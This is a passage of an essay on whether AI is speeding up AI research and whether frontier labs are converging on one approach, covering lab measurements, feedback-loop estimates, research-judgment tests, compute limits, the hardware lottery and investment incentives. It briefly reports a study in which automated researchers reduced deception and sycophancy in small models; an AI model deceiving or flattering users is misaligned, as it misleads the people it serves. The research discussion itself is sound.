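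The METR finding that matters most for the fallback assumption may be that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life". The faster pace came from people working with AI. It also appeared on an index of well-specified tasks, so it is weak evidence of whether models are getting better at learning on the job or choosing research questions.

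### Other measurements and how they fit together

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its research and development AI does, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) explains the method:

1. Anthropic sampled its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026 and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks in model development.
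2. It grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task.
4. A separate Claude model rated the result on a scale devised by Epoch AI, from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely on its own.

By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of it fully autonomously. One weakness is that Claude did the judging, and Epoch AI has found that models tend to overrate their own output. Another is that the measure doesn't track how much faster research went. If the 26% had taken no time and everything else had stayed the same, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks on which people and Claude work together.

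OpenAI's published figures measure how much its researchers use AI, but not how much faster their research goes as a result. Patel reports that the heaviest tenth of AI users among those researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of coding agents a day at the start of the summer to over $7,000 worth by the end of August. This shows that the researchers found the agents useful, or at least that they were allowed to spend the money. John Schulman of Thinking Machines told Patel in September that a model that writes far more code than a person still doesn't make a researcher a hundred times as productive, because its weak judgment in some areas slows down the rest of the work.

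In October, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organizational investment.

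In an interview published on November 29, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, had been a major factor in the company's recent gains. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did not say the process runs without people.

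These statements can all be true, though they seem to conflict. The simplest explanation is that they describe two companies, and Anthropic may get more out of its agents than Google does. They also describe different quantities. AI can lead a quarter of a company's tasks without doubling the pace of its research, and a company can release models more often without its models improving any faster.

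Kavukcuoglu's remark and his company's report could both be right for another reason. AI can be a major cause of progress without speeding it up, if progress would otherwise have slowed down. Suppose DeepMind's researchers raised their index by ten points last year. This year the easy ideas were gone, so they would have raised it by only eight without AI, but with AI they raised it by ten again. AI would then account for a fifth of this year's progress, and the graph would still be a straight line. A straight line therefore doesn't show that AI contributed nothing, but Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for AI's contribution, and he was promoting a new series of products.

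The companies also decide what to disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, says public information on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases. It concludes that the existing evidence is too weak to forecast how this research will develop.

### Whether the gains feed on themselves

If METR is right that overall progress has doubled, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, shows why in a post about it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats capability as the product of training compute and better methods. Suppose each normally contributes half the growth. If computing power grows no faster than before, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total, because

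½ + ½ × 3 = 2

If labor and experiments matter equally to improving methods, and the supply of experiments doesn't speed up, progress rises with the square root of labor, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labor. With other reasonable assumptions, Cotra gets a range of roughly four to nine times. She then raises her guess to about ten, because faster research also uses up the easier ideas faster. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

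Other estimates are quite different. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that overall progress would double if researchers worked five times as fast. It criticizes an earlier Anthropic estimate, which implied that they would need to work around 40 times as fast. This range is too wide for anyone to infer the pace of research from how productive researchers feel.

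The technology writer Ramez Naam doubts that AI self-improvement can keep itself going. In September, Naam (2026) estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to do so. If each improvement in AI led to another of equal size, progress would continue without outside help. If the loop were a fifth as strong, an improvement of 10 points would lead to another of 2, then 0.4, and so on, for a total of 12.5.

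METR's findings came out after Naam's essay and count against his view that progress isn't accelerating, at least at Anthropic. But they don't show that the loop sustains itself. A large but limited boost would double the pace once and then leave it level. Cotra points out that AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace, because the number of human staff can't grow much faster than before. A second doubling, without faster growth in computing power, would be much stronger evidence of a self-sustaining loop. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too.

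The fallback assumption doesn't require an intelligence explosion, however. If AGI is missing only two or three ideas, AI could help find them even if each gain led to a smaller one. Naam himself expects AI to progress incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology. His argument weakens forecasts of superintelligence within a year more than it weakens the companies' hope of solving continual learning.

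### Judging which ideas are good

AI agents can already do some research very well when somebody else has defined success. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is progress on methods, and it supports Patel's view that persistence can make up for a lot. But people had already identified the ten failures and could measure them, and getting to that point is much of the work when a problem is new.

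Choosing what to work on is harder. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. With so few pairs, random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of tests, so the best model was only just distinguishable from chance. Sarah Wang reran the test in November and reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026) that two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

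The result deserves some caution because the labels record what experts preferred, and experts sometimes prefer the wrong project. Safety proposals may also be harder to compare than proposals for making training more efficient, for which researchers can look up what has worked before. Still, the newer models were much better than their predecessors at mathematics and coding, without a corresponding improvement in research judgment.

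Patel would answer that an AI researcher with poor judgment can simply try everything. Whether that works depends on the resources each attempt takes.

### The price of an experiment

As ideas become plentiful, progress depends more on how well a company chooses among them and how many it can test. Suppose one new idea in a hundred improves a large model, and a company has enough chips for 20 large tests a month. If it picks ideas at random, it finds an improvement about once every five months. If its researchers choose well enough that one idea in ten works, it finds two a month. A million more untested ideas would change neither rate.

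This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process can't save more time than that part took. If a project needs two weeks of programming and two weeks of training, an infinitely fast programmer only halves its length. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was producing so much code. Models could take over the reviewing if they were reliable enough, but they can't so easily replace the chips. Even in Anthropic's scenario of full recursive self-improvement, computing power limits the pace, according to The Decoder.

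Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about how tightly computing power limits the pace of progress. Erdil doubts the feedback loop, which requires better AI to use a fixed pool of computing power so much more efficiently that progress continues for many orders of magnitude. Greenblatt's formula has no ceiling, so enough extra labor can always make up for missing chips, whereas Amdahl's law implies a ceiling that might be low. The truth is probably in between, because researchers can replace some large experiments, but not all, with small ones or careful reasoning.

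The faster engineering that Lambert predicts would also help. If agents cut the compute needed for a training run by 30%, the same chips can do 43% more runs. Small tests need even less compute, though they can miss methods that work only at large scale.

Computing power should hardly be an obstacle, though, to finding one of the missing abilities, learning from as little data as a child does. A system with that ability would, by definition, need little data to test. Training a model with 100 million parameters once through 100 million tokens takes about 6 × 10^16 operations, so the computing power for a single training run of 10^26 operations would be enough for more than a billion such tests. Some designs might show their advantage only in much larger networks, but even with a trillion parameters, the same computing power would be enough for over 160,000 tests. Academic researchers have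 been able to afford the small tests for years without finding a method that learns language as efficiently as a child. That suggests they lack the right idea more than the chips to test it, and an automated researcher would have to be good at coming up with ideas that nobody has thought to try.

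## Why the companies follow the same approach

If the main thing AI lacks is a new idea, the chance of finding it depends partly on how many different ideas people try. The leading companies, including those in China, mostly try the same one, which is to pretrain a transformer and then improve it with reinforcement learning.

The companies may follow the same approach because it is the best one available. They employ excellent researchers and have a great deal of money at stake. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment as useful evidence for forecasting, because it reflects informed bets by people with something to lose. But agreement is strong evidence only when people reach it independently. AI companies hire from one another, read the same papers, buy similar chips and compete on the same benchmarks, which could also explain why they agree.

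If the companies share an approach because it is the best one, those that try something else at scale should get worse results and return to it. If they share it because of circumstances, alternatives should fail largely because existing chips and software handle them badly, and most should never have been tested at scale.

### Ideas that suit the chips

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) is the best-known account of how circumstances can determine which method succeeds. An idea wins the hardware lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

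Her main example is deep learning. Researchers had backpropagation, the algorithm that works out how to adjust each parameter of a network, by the 1960s, and they had networks designed for images by the 1980s. Most of the field didn't take deep networks seriously until about three decades later. Training a network consists largely of multiplying matrices, which can be split into many small calculations that run at the same time. General-purpose processors were bad at this and spent much of their time moving data to and from memory. Graphics chips, designed for video games and animation, were good at it. In 2012, Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognize cats. A year later, another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

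Hooker worries that neural networks, which lost this lottery for decades, now win it at the expense of other ideas. When she wrote, a new chip cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop, so designers needed a use that would last, and they chose matrix multiplication. Capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to improve recognition of rotated objects, ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialized chips.

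This can badly distort comparisons between designs. Suppose a new design needs half as many operations as a transformer to reach the same ability, but existing chips run those operations at a tenth of the speed. Training it then takes five times as long, and a company that compares training costs will reject the more efficient design. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises this possibility for text diffusion, which writes a passage by repeatedly refining all of it instead of adding one token at a time.

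The Chinese company MiniMax ran a rare large test of an alternative. In January 2025 it released a model in which seven of every eight layers replaced standard attention with a version that needs much less computation on long texts. Later that year it went back to standard attention for its M2 model. Its engineers said that the more efficient versions did worse on reasoning with many steps, which suggests that standard attention was better. They also said that the supporting software was less mature, which is Hooker's point. Two other Chinese companies, Alibaba and Moonshot, meanwhile built models that mix the two kinds. So companies do test alternatives to parts of the transformer, and chips don't explain all the results. But a new kind of attention is a modest change. Testing a network of spiking neurons properly would require different chips, and no company has spent comparable sums on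 one.

In a later essay, *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Llama-3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Dubach writes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found a similar trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

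Parameter counts exaggerate the contrast, because Meta trained the small model on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. Llama-3 8B has less than a twentieth as many parameters as Falcon, but training it took about a fifth as much computing power. That is still a large reduction, but both models are transformers, so the comparison shows how much developers can improve their present approach and provides little evidence about whether a neglected alternative would do better.

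### How much AI research has narrowed

Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, sorted AI papers from a large online repository into several hundred topics and measured how diverse they were. One simple measure adds up the squares of the topics' shares, and a higher total means the papers are more concentrated in a few topics. Five topics with 20% of the papers each give 0.2, while one topic with 80% and four with 5% each give 0.65. Other measures also account for how different the topics are from one another.

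By most of these measures, diversity rose sharply after 2012 and stopped rising around 2017, although the number of papers kept growing fast. Papers with company authors were less diverse than the rest by every measure, and they concentrated on deep learning and the computing it needs. But commercial pressure can't be the whole cause, because Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were also among the least diverse institutions, though the estimates for single institutions are imprecise.

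Newer data show that computer science research has become more concentrated. Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, took the ten most distinctive keywords from the abstract of each of 7.2 million computer science papers. They calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword gets equal attention and approaches 1 if a single keyword gets nearly all of it. The coefficient hardly moved from 1990 until 2017, the year the transformer was introduced, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 by 2025. Of researchers' moves between AI, systems and theory, 54% were into AI.

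Lu and colleagues argue that a successful method can deplete the variety of ideas that its successor would have come from. This is plausible, since deep learning survived for decades with only a minority of researchers interested in it. But they accept that concentrating on one method can be efficient, and they say there is too little data since 2022 to claim definitely that ideas about language models are already running out.

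Research on subjects other than language models can grow even while its share of all papers shrinks. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, counted papers at five leading conferences. They found fewer than 340 papers a year with a keyword containing "language model" through 2022, and 3,720 out of 19,800 in 2025. Papers without such a keyword nearly doubled from 2022 to 2025, from about 8,400 to about 16,000. Some of these probably concern language models under another name, such as "agents", but research on other subjects has evidently not died out.

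The studies give different dates for when the narrowing began. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) dates it to about 2012, when Klinger and colleagues found diversity rising. The findings for recent years are more consistent. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) also finds that computer science papers are growing more alike as the field concentrates on deep learning and generative AI, with no similar change in physics or mathematics. None of these studies can show why research narrowed, because it would also narrow if everyone had correctly identified the best method. They also don't cover research that the companies keep secret.

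### What the companies copy and what they change

In Fast Company's *The AI industry's massive bet on transformer models may not be enough*, Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, says the industry is "just betting everything on copying GPT". He considers this a waste because the resulting models all do about the same thing. But he also praises the "incredible diversity" of Google DeepMind's AI team, and says researchers there, at Microsoft and at Sutskever's company are exploring architectures that might learn continually.

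The companies have a strong reason to look for other approaches. Anthropic has been spending nearly $40 billion a year on computing. A method that got the same results with half the computing power could save it up to $20 billion a year, or let it do twice as much. A company that knew of such a method would gain nothing by ignoring it just to use the same approach as its rivals.

Reasoning models show how this works. OpenAI released its first in September 2024, and Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic all had their own within six months. Goertzel is right that the companies copy one another, but they also copy departures from the usual method once somebody shows that they work. Such departures have added up since 2020:

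| | GPT-3 in 2020 | Leading models in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Text | Text, images and often video |
| Training after pretraining | None | Reinforcement learning, sometimes on the scale of pretraining |
| Context | About 2,000 tokens | Up to about a million tokens |
| Work before answering | None | Long chains of reasoning |
| Tools | None | Code, files and web browsing, through a harness |
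| Basic design | Transformer | Transformer, often with mixture of experts |
| Parameters after release | Frozen | Frozen |

The last two rows matter most to critics who want a new paradigm. Developers could add anything in the rows above to a working transformer and test it within months. A method that needed ten years of work before it performed well would have a much harder time gaining support, as neural networks once did.

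*Is AI progress slowing down?* argues that it is foolish to rely on company leaders' forecasts, because the leaders suddenly switched from praising larger models to praising test-time compute. The switch turned out well, but many of them had sounded just as confident about larger models before it.

### What researchers outside the companies think

The survey that the AI Now Institute cites against the companies comes from AAAI (2025), a professional association of AI researchers, and received 475 responses. In the March report, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. Fortune (2025) presented this as support for LeCun, who had said that just scaling up language models wouldn't lead to human-level AI.

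The wording fits the scale-alone view best. Respondents in the majority who took it to mean larger versions of existing models were rejecting only that view. Those who counted several more years of improvements as part of "current AI approaches" were also rejecting the scale-plus-improvement view. The wording allows either reading and doesn't address whether AGI needs a new paradigm. Hassabis, who suspects that one or two more breakthroughs are necessary, could have answered with the majority.

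The number of people behind the 76% is also uncertain, because respondents chose which subjects to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If a third answered the questions on AGI, the 76% represents about 120 people. Two-thirds of all respondents were mainly academics and 19% worked in corporate research, so the survey is better evidence of opinion outside the companies than inside them.

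In the same survey, 62% of respondents said that at least half of the technique behind human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, which challenges the companies more directly. That is close to a new-paradigm view, though it is unclear what half would mean in practice. Neural networks that write out their reasoning and use tools such as proof checkers have since proved famous conjectures. A respondent who gave that answer and counts the proof checker as symbolic AI could still claim to have been right.

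Opinion may have changed a good deal since then. When Sarma and colleagues were writing in early 2026, the most recent large survey of researchers' forecasts they could cite was conducted in 2023, before reasoning models existed. They also note that asking about the same milestone in different ways can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, which is another reason not to put much weight on one phrase in the AAAI survey.

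### Rivals with different methods

Several critics have raised large sums to test their own ideas. LeCun's AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the investment, according to TMTPost's *AI 没书可读之后，两个 AI 教父赌上了相反未来*. Constantin (2026) reports in *'I think he's completely deluded'* that the company is building world models for industry. Some of the best early evidence for its approach comes from V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, LeCun's former employer. After learning from a large collection of videos and then from about 62 hours of robot data, the model could direct a real robot arm to pick up and place objects without training on those particular tasks. This is impressive for so little robot data, but it is far from general intelligence.

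Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, reportedly raised $2 billion in 2025 at a $32 billion valuation. As of July 2026, it had no public product, and Sutskever has said it will release nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether he has found the better way of learning that he thinks is missing.

Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, has moved furthest away from learning from human data. It aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing programs (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). CFi.CN's *DeepMind六将加盟AI实验室 强化学习冲刺超级智能* (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April, a European record for a first funding round, and that four of its six new "cofounders" came from DeepMind. So far, the case for the company rests mainly on its staff's work at DeepMind, including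 AlphaGo and the StarCraft program AlphaStar.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* that Ineffable trains on Nvidia chips in Google's data centers. Systems that learn only from experience can therefore use the same chips as language models, so the hardware lottery doesn't explain very well why language models have had more success. It may instead affect which alternatives get money, since an investor can fund Silver without paying for a new kind of chip.

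Investors have funded these companies to try a different approach, and more money may follow. Emulate, a world-model company founded by former DeepMind researchers, was in talks in September to raise up to $700 million (Dina, 2026, *Former DeepMind world-model researchers' startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M*). But the three rounds raised by AMI Labs, Safe Superintelligence and Ineddable total about $4.1 billion, less than half of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter. Sutskever has argued that the gap in research is smaller than such figures suggest, because large companies use much of their computing power to serve customers. Even so, it's too early to hold the lack of a breakthrough against the startups.

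### Interests on both sides

The companies have a financial interest in this dispute. Predictions that AGI is near help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars that they and their investors are putting into computing, as Fortune observed in its report on the survey.

Many critics also have a commercial interest in their views. LeCun, Sutskever, Silver and Sutton have companies built around theirs. *Bigger models will no longer be performant* notes that Hooker co-founded Adaption Labs, Chollet co-founded Ndea to develop his approach, and Goertzel leads SingularityNET, which funds a rival design for AGI. Academics have a milder interest. They can't afford the largest training runs, so their work will matter more if progress depends on new ideas.

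LeCun and Amodei seem to have chosen their companies to fit opinions they already held. LeCun published his case for world models in 2022, when he worked for Meta and had no company of his own to promote. Amodei wrote down his hypothesis about scaling in 2017, four years before he co-founded Anthropic. Financial interests probably affect what people disclose more than what they believe. A company that saw its method approaching a limit would have good reason to keep quiet, and so would a startup whose alternative had failed.

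### Backing an approach that will probably fail

Even a sincere investment doesn't show that a company expects its approach to reach AGI. Suppose a company has to put its whole budget into one approach and makes these guesses:

- The existing approach has a 30% chance of reaching AGI, which would be worth $1 trillion. If it fails, the company still earns $100 billion from better products.
- The best alternative has a 4% chance of reaching AGI and earns nothing if it fails.

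The expected return, in billions of dollars, is then

existing approach: 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 100 = 370

alternative: 0.04 × 1,000 = 40

The company should back the existing approach even though it thinks the approach will probably fall short of AGI. This would be true even if it thought the chance of AGI was zero, because $100 billion from products is still more than $40 billion.

The best choice for each company may not be the best for the field. Suppose five identical companies back the existing approach and share the return, so that each expects $74 billion. A company that switched to the alternative could expect only $40 billion, so none switches. But suppose the other four would still have a 30% chance of reaching AGI between them, and the alternative would work only where the existing approach failed. One company's switch would then raise the chance that somebody reaches AGI from 30%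 to 34%. This would increase the field's expected value by $40 billion but reduce the switching company's by $34 billion.

Competition corrects some of this. With ten companies, each would expect $37 billion from the existing approach, so one of them would do better to switch. A startup that could never catch up with OpenAI by imitating it is in roughly this position. But a pioneer rarely keeps all the value it creates, as OpenAI found when its rivals copied reasoning models. If the company that switched could keep only a quarter of the value, it would expect $10 billion, and switching would be worthwhile only if more than 37 companies were sharing the existing approach. Klinger and colleagues describe the general problem that companies invest too little in variety because whoever pays to maintain an alternative gets only part of the benefit.

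The weakest assumption in this example is that the existing approach loses nothing when one company leaves. If the departure cut that approach's chance of success from 30% to 25%, the field's total would fall to 29%, and the switch would do harm. That could happen, because different companies have contributed different improvements. OpenAI developed reasoning models, for instance, and DeepMind showed how to balance model size against data. But a company could move only part of its budget. For one that spends $40 billion a year, 5% is $2 billion, as much as Safe Superintelligence raised in 2025, and losing that amount would probably have little effect on the existing approach.
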